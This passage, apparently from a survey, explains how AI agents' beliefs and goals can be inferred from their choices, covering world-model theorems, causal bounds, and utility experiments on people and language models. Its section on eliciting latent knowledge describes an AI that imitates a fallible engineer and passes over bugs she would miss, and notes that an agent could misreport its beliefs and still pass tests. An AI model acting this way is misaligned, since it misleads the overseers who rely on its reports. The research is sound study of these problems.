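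In a simpler kind of question, the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If a transition succeeds with probability 0.2, one success is slightly less likely than seven failures in a row (probability 0.21) but more likely than eight (0.17). If a perfect agent prefers seven failures to one success, and one success to eight failures, the probability must lie between about 0.19 and 0.20.

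At a depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them, but the method still worked well on average. For the agents with the most training, deeper goals reduced the error from 0.066 at a depth of 10 to 0.031 at 200, but increasing the depth to 600 reduced it no further.

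The agents' mistakes probably explain this floor. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average, and a frequency of around 0.2 estimated from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03. Deeper questions measure more precisely what the agent has learned, but they can't correct its errors. These agents also planned with an explicit world model built from their random walks. The method never used that model directly, but the experiment didn't test whether an agent built without a world model would acquire one.

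### The door and the robot's beliefs about it

The theorem recovers the true probabilities of the environment because the regret bound is defined relative to the best possible performance in the real world. Richens and colleagues contrast this with Savage's theorem, where the beliefs fitted to an agent may be unrelated to its environment.

To recover the agent's own beliefs, we replace the regret bound with the assumption that the agent's choices are within $\delta$ of the best *according to its own world model*. The questions and the calculation stay the same. Suppose the robot thinks that the door opens 30 per cent of the time, but it actually opens 70 per cent of the time. The robot will switch arms at 3. If we assume only that it acts sensibly on its beliefs, we correctly conclude that it thinks the door opens about 30 per cent of the time. Assuming that the robot is competent would lead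 us to the false conclusion that the door actually opens that often.

We can't tell which assumption to make from the agent's choices alone. We would also have to observe how often it succeeds. At $k=3$ it bets on at most three openings and succeeds about 1 per cent of the time, when it could have succeeded 99 per cent of the time. But we need some independent knowledge of the door to know that 99 per cent was possible.

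We also need to know that the robot has adopted the goal we gave it. Suppose it values raising its left arm as much as an extra 35 percentage points in its chance of success. It will then switch at 6, and we will underestimate the door. We can detect this preference by swapping the arms' roles, since the robot will then switch at 8. A robot with some other goal might still pass this check.

The theorem also doesn't establish how the agent uses its information. Richens and colleagues say it proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. An agent may also know more than its policy reveals, for instance if it understands the door but is bad at working out the odds. In such cases, examining the agent's internal workings may uncover this additional knowledge.

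### Random choices, hidden states and uneven skill

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random. These agents need a $\delta$ below 1/2, because an agent that tossed a coin to answer every either-or question would have at least half the best possible chance of success, and the observer would learn nothing. With a $\delta$ of 0.04, a true probability of 0.5 and 24 pushes, the error is at most 0.19, compared with a limit of about 0.10 for an agent that never randomises. Cifuentes also proves that an observer can recover the probabilities using only questions that compare two fixed sequences of results, such as a run of successes and a run of failures.

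*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) covers agents that randomise and have small regret only on average. The observer offers a series of two-way bets, records how likely the agent is to choose the first branch of each, and adds up these probabilities. We can do this for the door by setting $k$ to each number from 0 to 9. A perfect robot raises its right arm in seven of the ten cases, which gives an estimate of 0.7. If it randomises when $k$ is 6 or 7, the total changes only a little.

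Cifuentes also shows that the theorem still holds when the agent can't see which state it is in. Even a blind robot can meet the goals, because they have no time limit and it will eventually push the door ten times if it wanders about and acts at random. It needs to know only the probability that the door opens, so that it can calculate which arm to raise at the start.

Cifuentes points out that such a robot can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. The theorem fails if the goals are stated in terms of what the robot observes, and it may fail if delay is penalized. His analysis makes the original result less surprising. The either-or goals are long but require little navigation skill. Each one is close to a direct question about a single probability, and an agent that answers enough of them correctly must have information about that probability somewhere inside it.

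Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that real agents are good at some things and bad at others, so we learn little from a regret bound that covers all goals. They prove that an imperfect policy that depends only on the goal and the current state violates any such bound once the goals are deep enough. For example, an agent that does 1 per cent worse than the best policy at each sub-goal succeeds less than half as often as that policy after 69 sub-goals. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, whose bound applies only up to a fixed depth, but it limits the precision we can expect from real agents.

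Lu and colleagues instead check one transition at a time, using goals that depend on that transition alone. If the agent passes, the limit on the error is much smaller, about 0.02 for a probability of 0.5, a depth of 50 and a $\delta$ of 0.04. However, their check requires the true probability, or a good estimate from a simulator or records, so an observer who uses it already knows how the door behaves and learns whether the robot knows too.

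Knowing which transitions pass the check can be useful in itself. In a maze with 625 squares, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at transitions that had passed, and the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

They also prove that if an agent performs poorly on some set of goals, there is a model of the environment under which the same policy performs well, and this model must be wrong about at least one transition. For example, the choices of the robot that switches arms at 3 would be perfect if the door opened 30 per cent of the time. So an observer who looks for the environment that best explains an agent's choices may make the same mistakes about the environment as the agent.

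### New goals and new environments

The results so far vary the agent's goals in a fixed environment, but in 2024 Richens and Everitt studied agents whose environment changes. As Richens and colleagues summarise the result, an agent that adapts to enough of these changes must have learned a causal model, an account of what causes what. Levine notes that the theorem takes the agent's utility function as given, and that the known method for extracting the causal model needs unlimited, exact answers about the agent's policy. He also asks whether the extracted model uses the agent's variables or the observer's, since the two may divide up the world differently.

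Adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a lamp on a machine is usually on when the machine is hot. The heat may switch on the lamp, or the lamp may heat the machine. A robot can predict the results of its own actions just by knowing how often each combination of light and heat follows each action. But if somebody unscrews the bulb, the robot can't tell whether the machine will cool down unless it knows which causes which.

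Joseph Halpern and Evan Piermont also arrived at causal models in 2024, but they started closer to Savage. They showed that if an agent's behaviour satisfies certain axioms of rationality, we can describe the agent as maximising expected utility with a causal model. As with Savage, nothing guarantees that the model is accurate.

Observers often know only that an agent is competent in one environment, and want to predict what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far this is possible. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to its own causal model, and that it is "grounded", meaning that its model is right about the effects of every decision in the original environment. Their assumptions differ from those of the either-or theorem in several ways:

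| | Recovering transition probabilities | Predicting choices in a new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The observer sets many goals, and the agent pursues each of them | The agent has one goal, and the observer sees how well each outcome satisfies it |
| Optimality | Success close to the best possible in the real world | The best choice according to the agent's own model |
| Observation | The agent sees the whole state | Some causes may be hidden from both agent and observer |
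| Data | The agent's first action for each goal | The results of every decision in the original environment |

### Two treatments

In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose blood pressure also affects their recovery. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1, and the AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works at each level. We now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1, and to predict which treatment it will choose.

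In this example, patients come in five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart. The table lists the treatments that work for each type at the patient's usual blood pressure, and those that work under each of two world models when the drug has fixed blood pressure at level 1.

| Type of patient | Usual level | At the usual level | At level 1, first model | At level 1, second model |
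|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | only 1 | only 1 | only 1 |
| B | 0 | only 1 | neither | only 0 |
| C | 0 | only 0 | only 1 | only 0 |
| D | 1 | both | both | both |
| E | 0 | neither | only 1 | only 0 |
| **Success of treatment 0** | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Success of treatment 1** | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models fit all existing observations, because they agree about patients at their usual blood pressure. But an AI with the first model gives the new patients treatment 1, because it expects that treatment to work for 80 per cent of them, while an AI with the second gives them treatment 0 for the same reason. We can't tell from an AI's past behaviour which of the two models it has.

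The data do limit what the AI can believe. Types A and D are already at level 1, so the drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 works for both types and treatment 0 for only one, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.2. Nobody has ever seen the other three types at level 1. The AI may think that only treatment 1 would work for them, which adds 0.6 to its advantage, or that only treatment 0 would, which subtracts 0.6. So in the AI's view, the advantage of treatment 1 lies somewhere between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues state this as two lower bounds, one for each treatment's advantage over the other. Write $P_1$ and $P_0$ for the probabilities observed under treatments 1 and 0. The bounds are then

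$$P_1(\text{level 1, recovers})+P_0(\text{level 1, doesn't recover})-1=0.4+0.2-1=-0.4$$

for treatment 1, and 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8 for treatment 0. We could rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's bound were above zero, and here both are negative.

We can make a prediction if level 1 is common enough in the original data. Suppose 80 per cent of patients were already at level 1, and treatment 1 worked for all of them but treatment 0 for only half. The bound for treatment 1 would be 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, so the AI would choose treatment 1 whatever it believed about the remaining 20 per cent. Bellot and colleagues prove that their condition is exact, so if it does not rule out a decision, some world model that fits the data makes that decision optimal.

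Data on more patients from the same hospital wouldn't help, since the bounds already assume we know every frequency exactly. It would help to know that the AI is also grounded in a second environment, such as a trial in which doctors controlled some patients' blood pressure.

### A change that nobody describes

In this example, the AI knows exactly what the second drug does. Suppose instead that we tell it only that something about blood pressure works differently at a new hospital. Bellot and colleagues prove that its past behaviour then doesn't restrict its choice at all. When it meets a patient at level 1, it may think that the change has put only type B patients at that level. Under the second model, treatment 0 cures all of these patients and treatment 1 cures none. Or it may think that only type C patients are at that level. Under the first model, treatment 1 cures all of these patients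 and treatment 0 cures none. The advantage of treatment 1 can therefore be anything from −1 to 1.

Partial information about the change restores some limits. Suppose the AI learns that 90 per cent of patients at the new hospital are at level 1, compared with 40 per cent at the old one. The lower bounds for a patient at level 1 are then about −0.55 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0. We still can't predict which treatment the AI will choose, but these bounds aren't exact, so it may be more predictable than they suggest.

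The assumption that the AI is perfectly grounded can also be too strong. Bellot and colleagues let the AI's probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation, so it misjudges no event's probability by more than 10 percentage points. This lowers the bounds in the original example from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. They also consider an AI that doesn't always notice small differences in expected utility. To rule out a decision, the observer then needs a bound above some positive threshold instead of just above zero.

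Some beliefs cannot be inferred from an AI's behaviour, even in the original environment. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can never learn this way whether the AI believes a patient would have done equally well if she had belonged to a different group, such as a different sex. Beliefs about harm are easier to bound. If we know only that treatment 0 works for 40 per cent of patients and treatment 1 for 60 per cent, we can infer that the AI's estimate of the share of patients who would recover with treatment 0 but not with treatment 1 is between 0 and 40 per cent.

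### An agent with a proxy goal

Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that doesn't quite pursue the goal its developers measure. Suppose the developers record recovery with a blood test, but the AI has its own idea of health. We assume only that when the test indicates a patient is healthy, the AI also considers the patient healthy with probability at least $\alpha$.

In the original data, 40 per cent of patients were at level 1 and tested healthy after treatment 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, the AI counts at least 36 per cent of all patients as successes for treatment 1. But it might believe that treatment 0 would make everybody at level 1 healthy by its own definition. The bound for treatment 1 is therefore 0.36 − 1, or −0.64, and the same calculation gives −0.82 for treatment 0. If $\alpha$ is 0, both bounds fall to −1 and we learn nothing.

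Even if $\alpha$ is 1, the bound for treatment 1 is only −0.6, which is worse than the −0.4 we had when the AI shared the developers' goal. The bound is worse because the AI may also count patients as healthy when the test says they are ill. To get back to −0.4, we would have to know that the AI agrees with the test in both directions.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues, including Everitt and Richens, say in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that this analysis covers only proxies that are correlated with the real goal when the environment changes. That reading seems too narrow, since the calculation uses the correlation only in the original data and allows the AI's idea of health to differ from the test everywhere else. But it does need some correlation there, and the observer can't establish it from the AI's choices.

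### Asking the agent what it believes

Training an AI to tell us what it believes might seem easier. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed this as the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. It is hardest when we can't check the answers ourselves. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it reports what the AI thinks is most likely. They prove that in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable AI with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. So it seems we could train an AI to be honest by rewarding correct answers.

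Suppose we train an AI to say whether pieces of computer code are correct, and an engineer checks its answers. She never makes a mistake about the code used in training, but there are subtle bugs that she would miss. Two goals now fit the AI's behaviour perfectly:

- to say whether the code is correct, or
- to say what the engineer would conclude.

An honest AI and an AI that imitates the engineer both get every answer right in training. They may understand the code equally well, though the imitator also needs to understand the engineer to predict her mistakes. When they later see a program with a subtle bug that the engineer would miss, the honest AI reports the bug and the imitator says the program is correct.

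Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method doesn't favour one AI over another when both do equally well in training, it may produce the imitator, even if the feedback is always correct. If the engineer makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, then an AI that performs perfectly by her standard, in training and under any change to the environment, must be an imitator.

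The impossibility theorem doesn't estimate how likely the imitator is when the feedback is perfect. It also applies only to training methods that choose between AIs purely by performance, whereas developers might be able to look inside the system or have another reason to expect one goal over the other. The proof also assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. If the AI has no concept that corresponds to "correct code", it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

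## Choice experiments with people and language models

Many of the theorems above assume that the agent maximises expected utility, or comes close. Experimenters have tested this assumption on people and, more recently, on language models. They don't know what the subjects believe or want, so they check whether any beliefs and utilities would fit the subjects' choices.

### Bets on a bag of chips

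Echenique and colleagues ran one such test with 127 students in California. A bag held 30 blue, yellow and red chips in unknown proportions. In each of 20 questions, a student divided 100 tokens between two accounts. In half the questions, the first account paid if a chip drawn from the bag was blue, and the second if it was yellow or red. In the other half, the first paid on blue or yellow, and the second on red. The cash value of a token in each account changed from question to question, so the accounts worked like securities with changing prices. The experimenters paid each student for one randomly chosen answer.

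The students also answered 20 questions about whether a simulated share price would rise, fall or stay roughly the same. So did 764 adults from a US survey panel, but the analysis covers only the 501 who used a desktop or laptop, because the task was hard to follow on a small screen.

| Share of people whose choices fit | Students, chips | Students, shares | Adults, shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some utility function | 67% | 58% | 44% |
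| A basic condition for having probabilities | 62% | 48% | 40% |
| Expected utility | under 10% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Maxmin expected utility | under 10% | 0% | 2.0% |

The condition in the second row assumes that if someone buys more of the more expensive of two securities, she must think its event is more likely. She fails if she buys more of one security when it is more expensive in one question, and more of the other when that one is more expensive in another question. She also fails if she puts less money on "blue or yellow" than on "blue" at the same prices. People who pass may still not have definite probabilities. But many more people pass this test than the one for expected utility, so an observer may be able to learn which events someone thinks are more likely even if she doesn't maximise expected utility.

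To see how often careless choices would pass these tests, Echenique and colleagues simulated 10,000 people who chose at random. Only 3 per cent made choices that fitted some utility function, and none made choices that fitted expected utility. When the simulation instead took each answer from a randomly chosen student, 19 to 26 per cent fitted some utility function. The students' own pass rates were more than twice as high, so most of them had some consistent way of choosing.

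The test of expected utility can be too strict, because a single mistake can fail someone who follows the theory almost perfectly. Echenique and colleagues therefore supposed that people misjudge prices, and calculated the smallest misjudgement that would reconcile each person's choices with expected utility. The average adult would have to misjudge relative prices by a factor of up to 2.6 between one question and another, compared with 2.7 for random choices. People did only slightly better than chance, although the difference is statistically significant. Assuming instead that people consider the worst case over a set of priors hardly reduced the misjudgement required.

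I would not conclude that people bet almost at random.

About nine in ten students tended to buy less of a security when it cost more, as the theory predicts. Andrews also points out that the measure depends only on the order of the payments, not their size, so someone who puts a few cents too much into one account can look as inconsistent as someone who puts everything there.

The same people also chose between a bag with equal numbers of orange and green chips and a bag with an unknown mixture. In the laboratory, 44 per cent of students chose the known bag every time, even when the other bag paid 50 cents more. These students can't have been indifferent between the bags, so they were averse to unknown odds. But this aversion didn't rise steadily with a person's distance from expected utility, either in the laboratory or on the panel, so it doesn't explain most of the failures.

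### Near misses

Economists usually measure inconsistency with the critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, we shrink every budget by the same proportion until the purchases stop contradicting each other, and report the share of the budget that is left. In the earlier example, a shopper spent 24 coins a week and could have bought the other week's basket for 21. If we count only baskets that cost less than 21 coins as affordable, the contradiction disappears. Her score is 21/24, or 0.875, which economists interpret to mean that she wasted up to an eighth of her money. The students in California averaged over 0.98 and the adults 0.97.

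In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) extended this index to expected utility and competing theories. They reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three securities 50 times. The second security paid off in a state with a known probability of 1/3. The first and third paid off in states whose probabilities were unknown but added up to 2/3. Unlike Echenique and colleagues, they didn't assume that people are averse to risk.

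Only 20 of the 154 fitted some utility function exactly, and nobody fitted expected utility. The scores of individual subjects are more informative:

| What the person did | Some utility function | Caution about unknown odds allowed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent the same on each security | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Bought almost only the cheapest | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Held nearly equal amounts of the two securities with unknown odds | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.660 |

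Someone with logarithmic utility who thinks the three states equally likely maximises expected utility by spending the same on each security. A risk-neutral person with the same beliefs would buy only the cheapest. The person in the last row chose securities so that her payment hardly depended on the unknown odds, and no single prior comes close to explaining her choices.

To explain such people, Dembo and colleagues tried a rule that gives extra weight to the worse of the two payments with unknown odds:

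$$U=\tfrac13\,u(x_2)+\tfrac23\big[\alpha\,u(\min\{x_1,x_3\})+(1-\alpha)\,u(\max\{x_1,x_3\})\big].$$

Here $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the payments from the three securities. If $\alpha$ is 1/2, this is expected utility with equal probabilities, and a higher $\alpha$ means more caution. The rule raises the score of the person in the last row from 0.660 to 0.852. For most people the best value of $\alpha$ was just above 1/2.

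We couldn't tell from even a perfect fit what someone believes about the unknown odds. An $\alpha$ of 3/4 fits a person who considers every possible division of the 2/3 and gives the best case some weight. It also fits someone who looks only at the worst case but is sure that each unknown state has a probability of at least 1/6. We met the same problem with Beth and Carol, who made the same bets on Ellsberg's urn for different reasons.

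About 29 per cent of people scored above 0.9 for expected utility. The figure rises to 50 per cent if we score each person by whichever explanation fits better, expected utility or a single prior without expected utility. Each explanation fitted better for a little over two fifths of the sample, so an observer who applied one theory to everybody would misread many of them.

Echenique and colleagues found that allowing for multiple priors explained almost nothing, which seems to conflict with this result. The two studies agree on exact tests, which hardly anybody passes under either theory. But Dembo and colleagues allow people to seek out unknown odds as well as avoid them, and their subjects could compare securities with known and unknown odds in the same choice. Those differences probably account for much of the disagreement.

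Unknown odds can't be the main reason people depart from expected utility. Dembo and colleagues compared their results with a companion experiment, in which 168 people made the same kind of choices knowing that each state had a probability of 1/3. The scores for expected utility were very similar in the two experiments. Most of the 168 people's departures came from contradictory choices and from buying dominated portfolios, rather than from the failures of independence in Allais's example. A portfolio is dominated if, when all states are equally likely, it holds more of a more expensive security than of a cheaper one, because the buyer could swap the two amounts, keep the same chances and save money.

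Other experiments suggest that a set of priors doesn't always explain aversion to unknown odds. Halevy (2007), whose work Dembo and colleagues summarise, asked people to value bets on four urns. One had known odds, one had unknown odds, and for the other two, a first draw with known odds determined the odds of the second. Someone who multiplies out the probabilities values these two-stage urns the same as an ordinary urn with the same overall odds. If she also has a set of priors and assumes the worst, she will place a lower value only on the urn with unknown odds. A person who values the two-stage urns lower as well must be reacting to something else, perhaps the complexity of the bet. Halevy found that each theory he considered described some of his subjects, but none described them all.

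Dembo and colleagues warn that if we sort people by theory without first checking that their choices fit some utility function, we can mistake ordinary errors for attitudes to unknown odds. Paying for one randomly chosen answer can also affect the results by letting a worst-case agent hedge, as we saw with Ellsberg's bets. Baillon, Halevy and Li found that paying this way roughly halves measured aversion to unknown odds. Hedging is harder in an experiment with 50 different budgets, because people can't see the later ones in advance.

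### Language models with a budget

Experimenters can cheaply put thousands of questions to a language model, and ask each one in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. In an early experiment that Andrews describes, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods, in choices about risk, time, sharing with others, and food. The model's average efficiency score was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's scores in similar experiments.

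These scores show less than they seem to. A model that always spent half its budget on each good, whatever the goods were, would score a perfect 1, because that rule maximises the product of the two quantities. Chen and colleagues also used relatively few budgets and only two goods. With two goods, any inconsistent set of purchases includes two that directly contradict each other, whereas with three, purchases can form a longer inconsistent cycle in which no two conflict. Andrews concludes that the test was powerful enough for Chen and colleagues' purposes but that richer tests could reveal more.

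The results also depend on the role the model plays. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Wen, in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices substantially less consistent. He recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions, since we have no reason to expect two characters to share beliefs or preferences. If the role is fixed, though, consistent answers may describe only that character.

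### Utilities for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on a much wider range of choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug, receiving 5,000 dollars, or physicists discovering a new particle. They gave each model two descriptions at a time and required it to choose one. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in 10 of the trials.

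They then gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and assumed that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The more often a model chooses $x$, the larger the gap in utility must be relative to the noise. To test the fit, they predicted the model's choices between pairs that they had not used to estimate the utilities.

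These predictions were right 92 per cent of the time for GPT-4o, compared with 50 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. Models with higher scores on a test of general knowledge had more predictable preferences (correlation 0.76). In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples violated transitivity.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested expected utility directly. They used a model's choices to estimate its utility for a lottery, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, and compared this with the average utility of the prizes. The two were closer in more capable models, including when the model had to judge the probabilities itself, as in a question about an election. When the model judges the probabilities, though, a mismatch could come from the experimenters' assumptions about its beliefs as well as from its utilities.

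A model that always picks the option listed first will look indifferent when the two orders are combined, because it will have chosen each outcome half the time. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent can be indifferent between two options and still have complete preferences. Other papers define completeness differently, so a model could do well by one standard and badly by another. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses the standard definition, that the agent can compare any two lotteries. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures completeness as the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu.

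Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) tested language models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and found widespread violations. Models that reasoned longer before answering violated the axioms less. The models were also averse to gambles with unknown odds. These findings are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a utility function can predict most of a model's choices even if the model violates the axioms in many cases.

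### Better and worse versions of an outcome

If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should normally still prefer A after we improve A. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this idea to test whether fitted utilities carry over to new options. They took 100 descriptions from the earlier study and made a ladder of seven versions of each, with more of some valued feature at every step. One ladder might run from a country that slightly relaxes its censorship to one that abolishes it. They used another language model to help check that each step was an improvement.

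The researchers compared every version with 30 other descriptions, asking each question 20 times. For each ladder and each of the 30 descriptions, this gives a curve of seven frequencies, showing how often the model chose each version over that description. A coherent model's curve should never fall as the version improves. On average across 16 model configurations, only 60 per cent of curves met this condition. Yet when the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97 per cent of the time. So a model might choose version 5 over version 4, but choose version 4 more often than version 5 when each is compared with some third outcome.

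The pass rate is a crude measure of coherence because a flat curve also passes, so a model that rejected every version of a description would have a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80 per cent, but only 58 per cent of its curves showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest figure in the study. A version of GLM-4.5 with only its initial training on text showed a reliable trend in 87 per cent of its curves, but only 10 per cent passed, because the rest contained small dips.

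Ajayi and colleagues found that pass rates did not rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. Turning reasoning on raised the pass rate of the full model from 41 to 59 per cent, and of the smallest, Nano, from 25 to 58 per cent. But reasoning also made reliable trends less common in all three sizes, so some of the gain may come from flatter and more decisive answers rather than more coherent values.

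Results also varied by subject. With reasoning on, 89 per cent of curves passed for outcomes about life and species, but only 39 per cent for those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this is because models reproduce disagreements in their training data. An observer who estimates utilities from one subject shouldn't assume that those estimates will be as reliable in another.

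These results are consistent with the 92 per cent accuracy that Mazeika and colleagues found, because their test covered new comparisons between outcomes that already had estimated utilities, while the ladders introduce new outcomes. Even so, a version's position on its ladder helped to predict held-out choices for about 95 per cent of ladders. The models' answers follow a general tendency, but not closely enough to rank similar options reliably.

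### Stated beliefs and medical decisions

An experimenter can also ask a language model for its probabilities and check them against its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Yamin and colleagues, compares the two in four medical tasks: diagnosing heart disease and diabetes, and finding the causes of fever and crying in children. In one conversation, a model read about a patient and stated the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, it read the same information and decided whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The experimenters tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using 200 cases per task and five repetitions.

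They tested whether the models met two requirements that any near-rational agent should meet if its utilities depend only on its action and the patient's true condition. They did this without assuming how the models value correct diagnoses or mistakes.

The stated probability should reflect everything the agent knows that bears on its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it in only some of them. If the patients it diagnoses have the disease more often than the rest, its decisions contain information that its stated probability does not. This happened in all 16 combinations of model and task. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 15 per cent on average for Llama, and by 5 or 6 per cent for the other models.

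A model can fail this test without concealing anything. If it rounds its stated probabilities to the nearest 10 per cent but decides using finer distinctions, its decisions will contain information that the stated probabilities lack. The same is true if its stated probabilities fluctuate from one conversation to the next. Failure shows that the stated probability is an incomplete summary of the information the model uses to decide, but not why it is incomplete.

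The other condition is that, as the stated probability rises, the model should shift towards actions that are relatively more valuable if the patient has the medical condition. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met this requirement and one clearly violated it. The other six were consistent with a weaker version, in which decisions need not change every time the probability does.

Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are all an observer can test with this kind of data. If both hold, some near-rational agent with the stated beliefs would behave exactly as the model does. Neither condition is enough alone. For example, an agent that states random probabilities and acts at random satisfies the first. Passing both doesn't prove that the model is honest, because a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

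Beliefs can also guide decisions without obeying the rules of probability. For example, the overall chance that a patient has a disease should equal the average of the chances for smokers and non-smokers, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to each group. In a test of this kind of consistency, all the models typically made larger errors than a simple statistical baseline, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

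### Hypothetical choices

Experimenters can give people a reason to choose carefully by paying them. Yamin and colleagues note that this is hard to do credibly with a language model. When a model chooses 5,000 dollars over a mug, it receives neither, and its answer may reflect only what people usually write.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for evidence that the fitted utilities influence other behaviour. They asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and checked whether the models chose the option with the highest fitted utility. Larger models did so more often, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did so only 37 per cent of the time. These answers are still hypothetical, so the results show that one kind of answer predicts another, but not that either predicts what a model would do with real money or a real patient.

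Models deny valuing some people's lives above others' when asked directly, but Mazeika and colleagues inferred from their choices that they do. That inference relies on utilities estimated from many separate comparisons, and the ladder experiment shows that such comparisons can be inconsistent with one another. The models' internal activity gives the utilities some support. With a simple formula, the experimenters could predict the utilities from larger models' internal activity almost as well as from those models' choices, but they had little success with smaller models.

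### Tests without an answer key

Andrews proposes applying representation theorems to language models more systematically, by generating artificial choice problems, collecting a model's answers and measuring how far they are from satisfying the theorems' axioms. This test doesn't require known correct answers, because it only compares the model's answers with each other. Developers could use the same measure as a penalty in training.

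In his simplest example, a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to dry weather. If it accepts bets at those odds, we can sell it two tickets, one for 0.60 that pays 1 if it rains and one for 0.50 that pays 1 if it stays dry. The model pays 1.10 and gets back 1 whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that such a guaranteed loss is possible exactly when the stated probabilities don't fit any probability distribution. The penalty is the largest guaranteed loss per unit staked. Each ticket's stake is its payout of 1, so the penalty here is 0.10/2 = 0.05.

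Andrews's second test uses Afriat's theorem and the efficiency index. The third uses Echenique and Saito's condition to test beliefs and utilities together. The investor described earlier bought 2 units of A and 1 of B when A cost 1.5 times as much as B, then 3 of A and 4 of B when the prices were equal. These purchases violate the condition because 2 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 3. To measure the violation, Andrews multiplies the larger payment in every comparison by a number $e$ between 0 and 1, and finds the largest $e$ at which the violation disappears. Here that is 0.75, which makes the second comparison 3 against 3, so the investor's penalty is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$. Unlike the measure based on misjudged prices, this penalty changes smoothly with the amounts she buys, provided they are all positive.

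A model that passes one of these tests has answered as some rational agent would, in the sense of that theorem. No further test of the same answers could show otherwise, since the axioms are sufficient as well as necessary. This is an advantage over checking only a few axioms. But the model may pass with an absurd prior or a harmful goal, and usually many priors and utility functions will fit its answers. Andrews therefore presents his tests as a supplement to other ways of evaluating and training models. Someone who thinks caution about unknown odds is reasonable should also use a weaker standard than expected utility.

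He recommends describing the same problem in several ways and counting any inconsistency against the model. This makes the test harder to pass with a rule that works for only one wording. A model trained on these penalties might still learn to be consistent only about artificial budgets.

In August 2026, Andrews knew of no experiment that had applied his third test, or a similar one, to a language model. Mazeika and colleagues tested expected utility without inferring beliefs and utilities jointly from choices, and Yamin and colleagues relied on the models' stated beliefs.

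Such an experiment would be easy to run, since a language model could answer the budget questions economists have already given people. The human results suggest that the experimenter should measure how close the model comes to passing as well as whether it passes, and compare its scores with those of simple rules. A model that always bought equal amounts of every security would fit expected utility perfectly at any prices. But any prior that gave every state a positive probability would explain its choices, so the observer would learn nothing about which states it thought likely.

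## What a benchmark score shows about an AI system's beliefs and goals

Developers mostly test AI systems on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The examiner decides what each answer is worth and sees only how well the system performs, whereas in the choice experiments above, the subject decided what each outcome was worth and the experimenter tried to infer it. If the system wants exactly what the examiner rewards, its answers reveal something about its beliefs, but if it also wants something else, different beliefs can produce the same answers.

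### Answering and abstaining

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $c$ points, and a blank earns nothing. If a system thinks its best answer is right with probability $p$, it expects to gain $p-c(1-p)$ points by answering. A system that values only its score therefore answers when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If the examiner counts only right answers, $c$ is 0 and the threshold is 0. The system then answers every question, so we learn nothing about its confidence. If $c$ is 1, an answer shows that its confidence is above 0.5, and if $c$ is 3, an answer shows that it is above 0.75.

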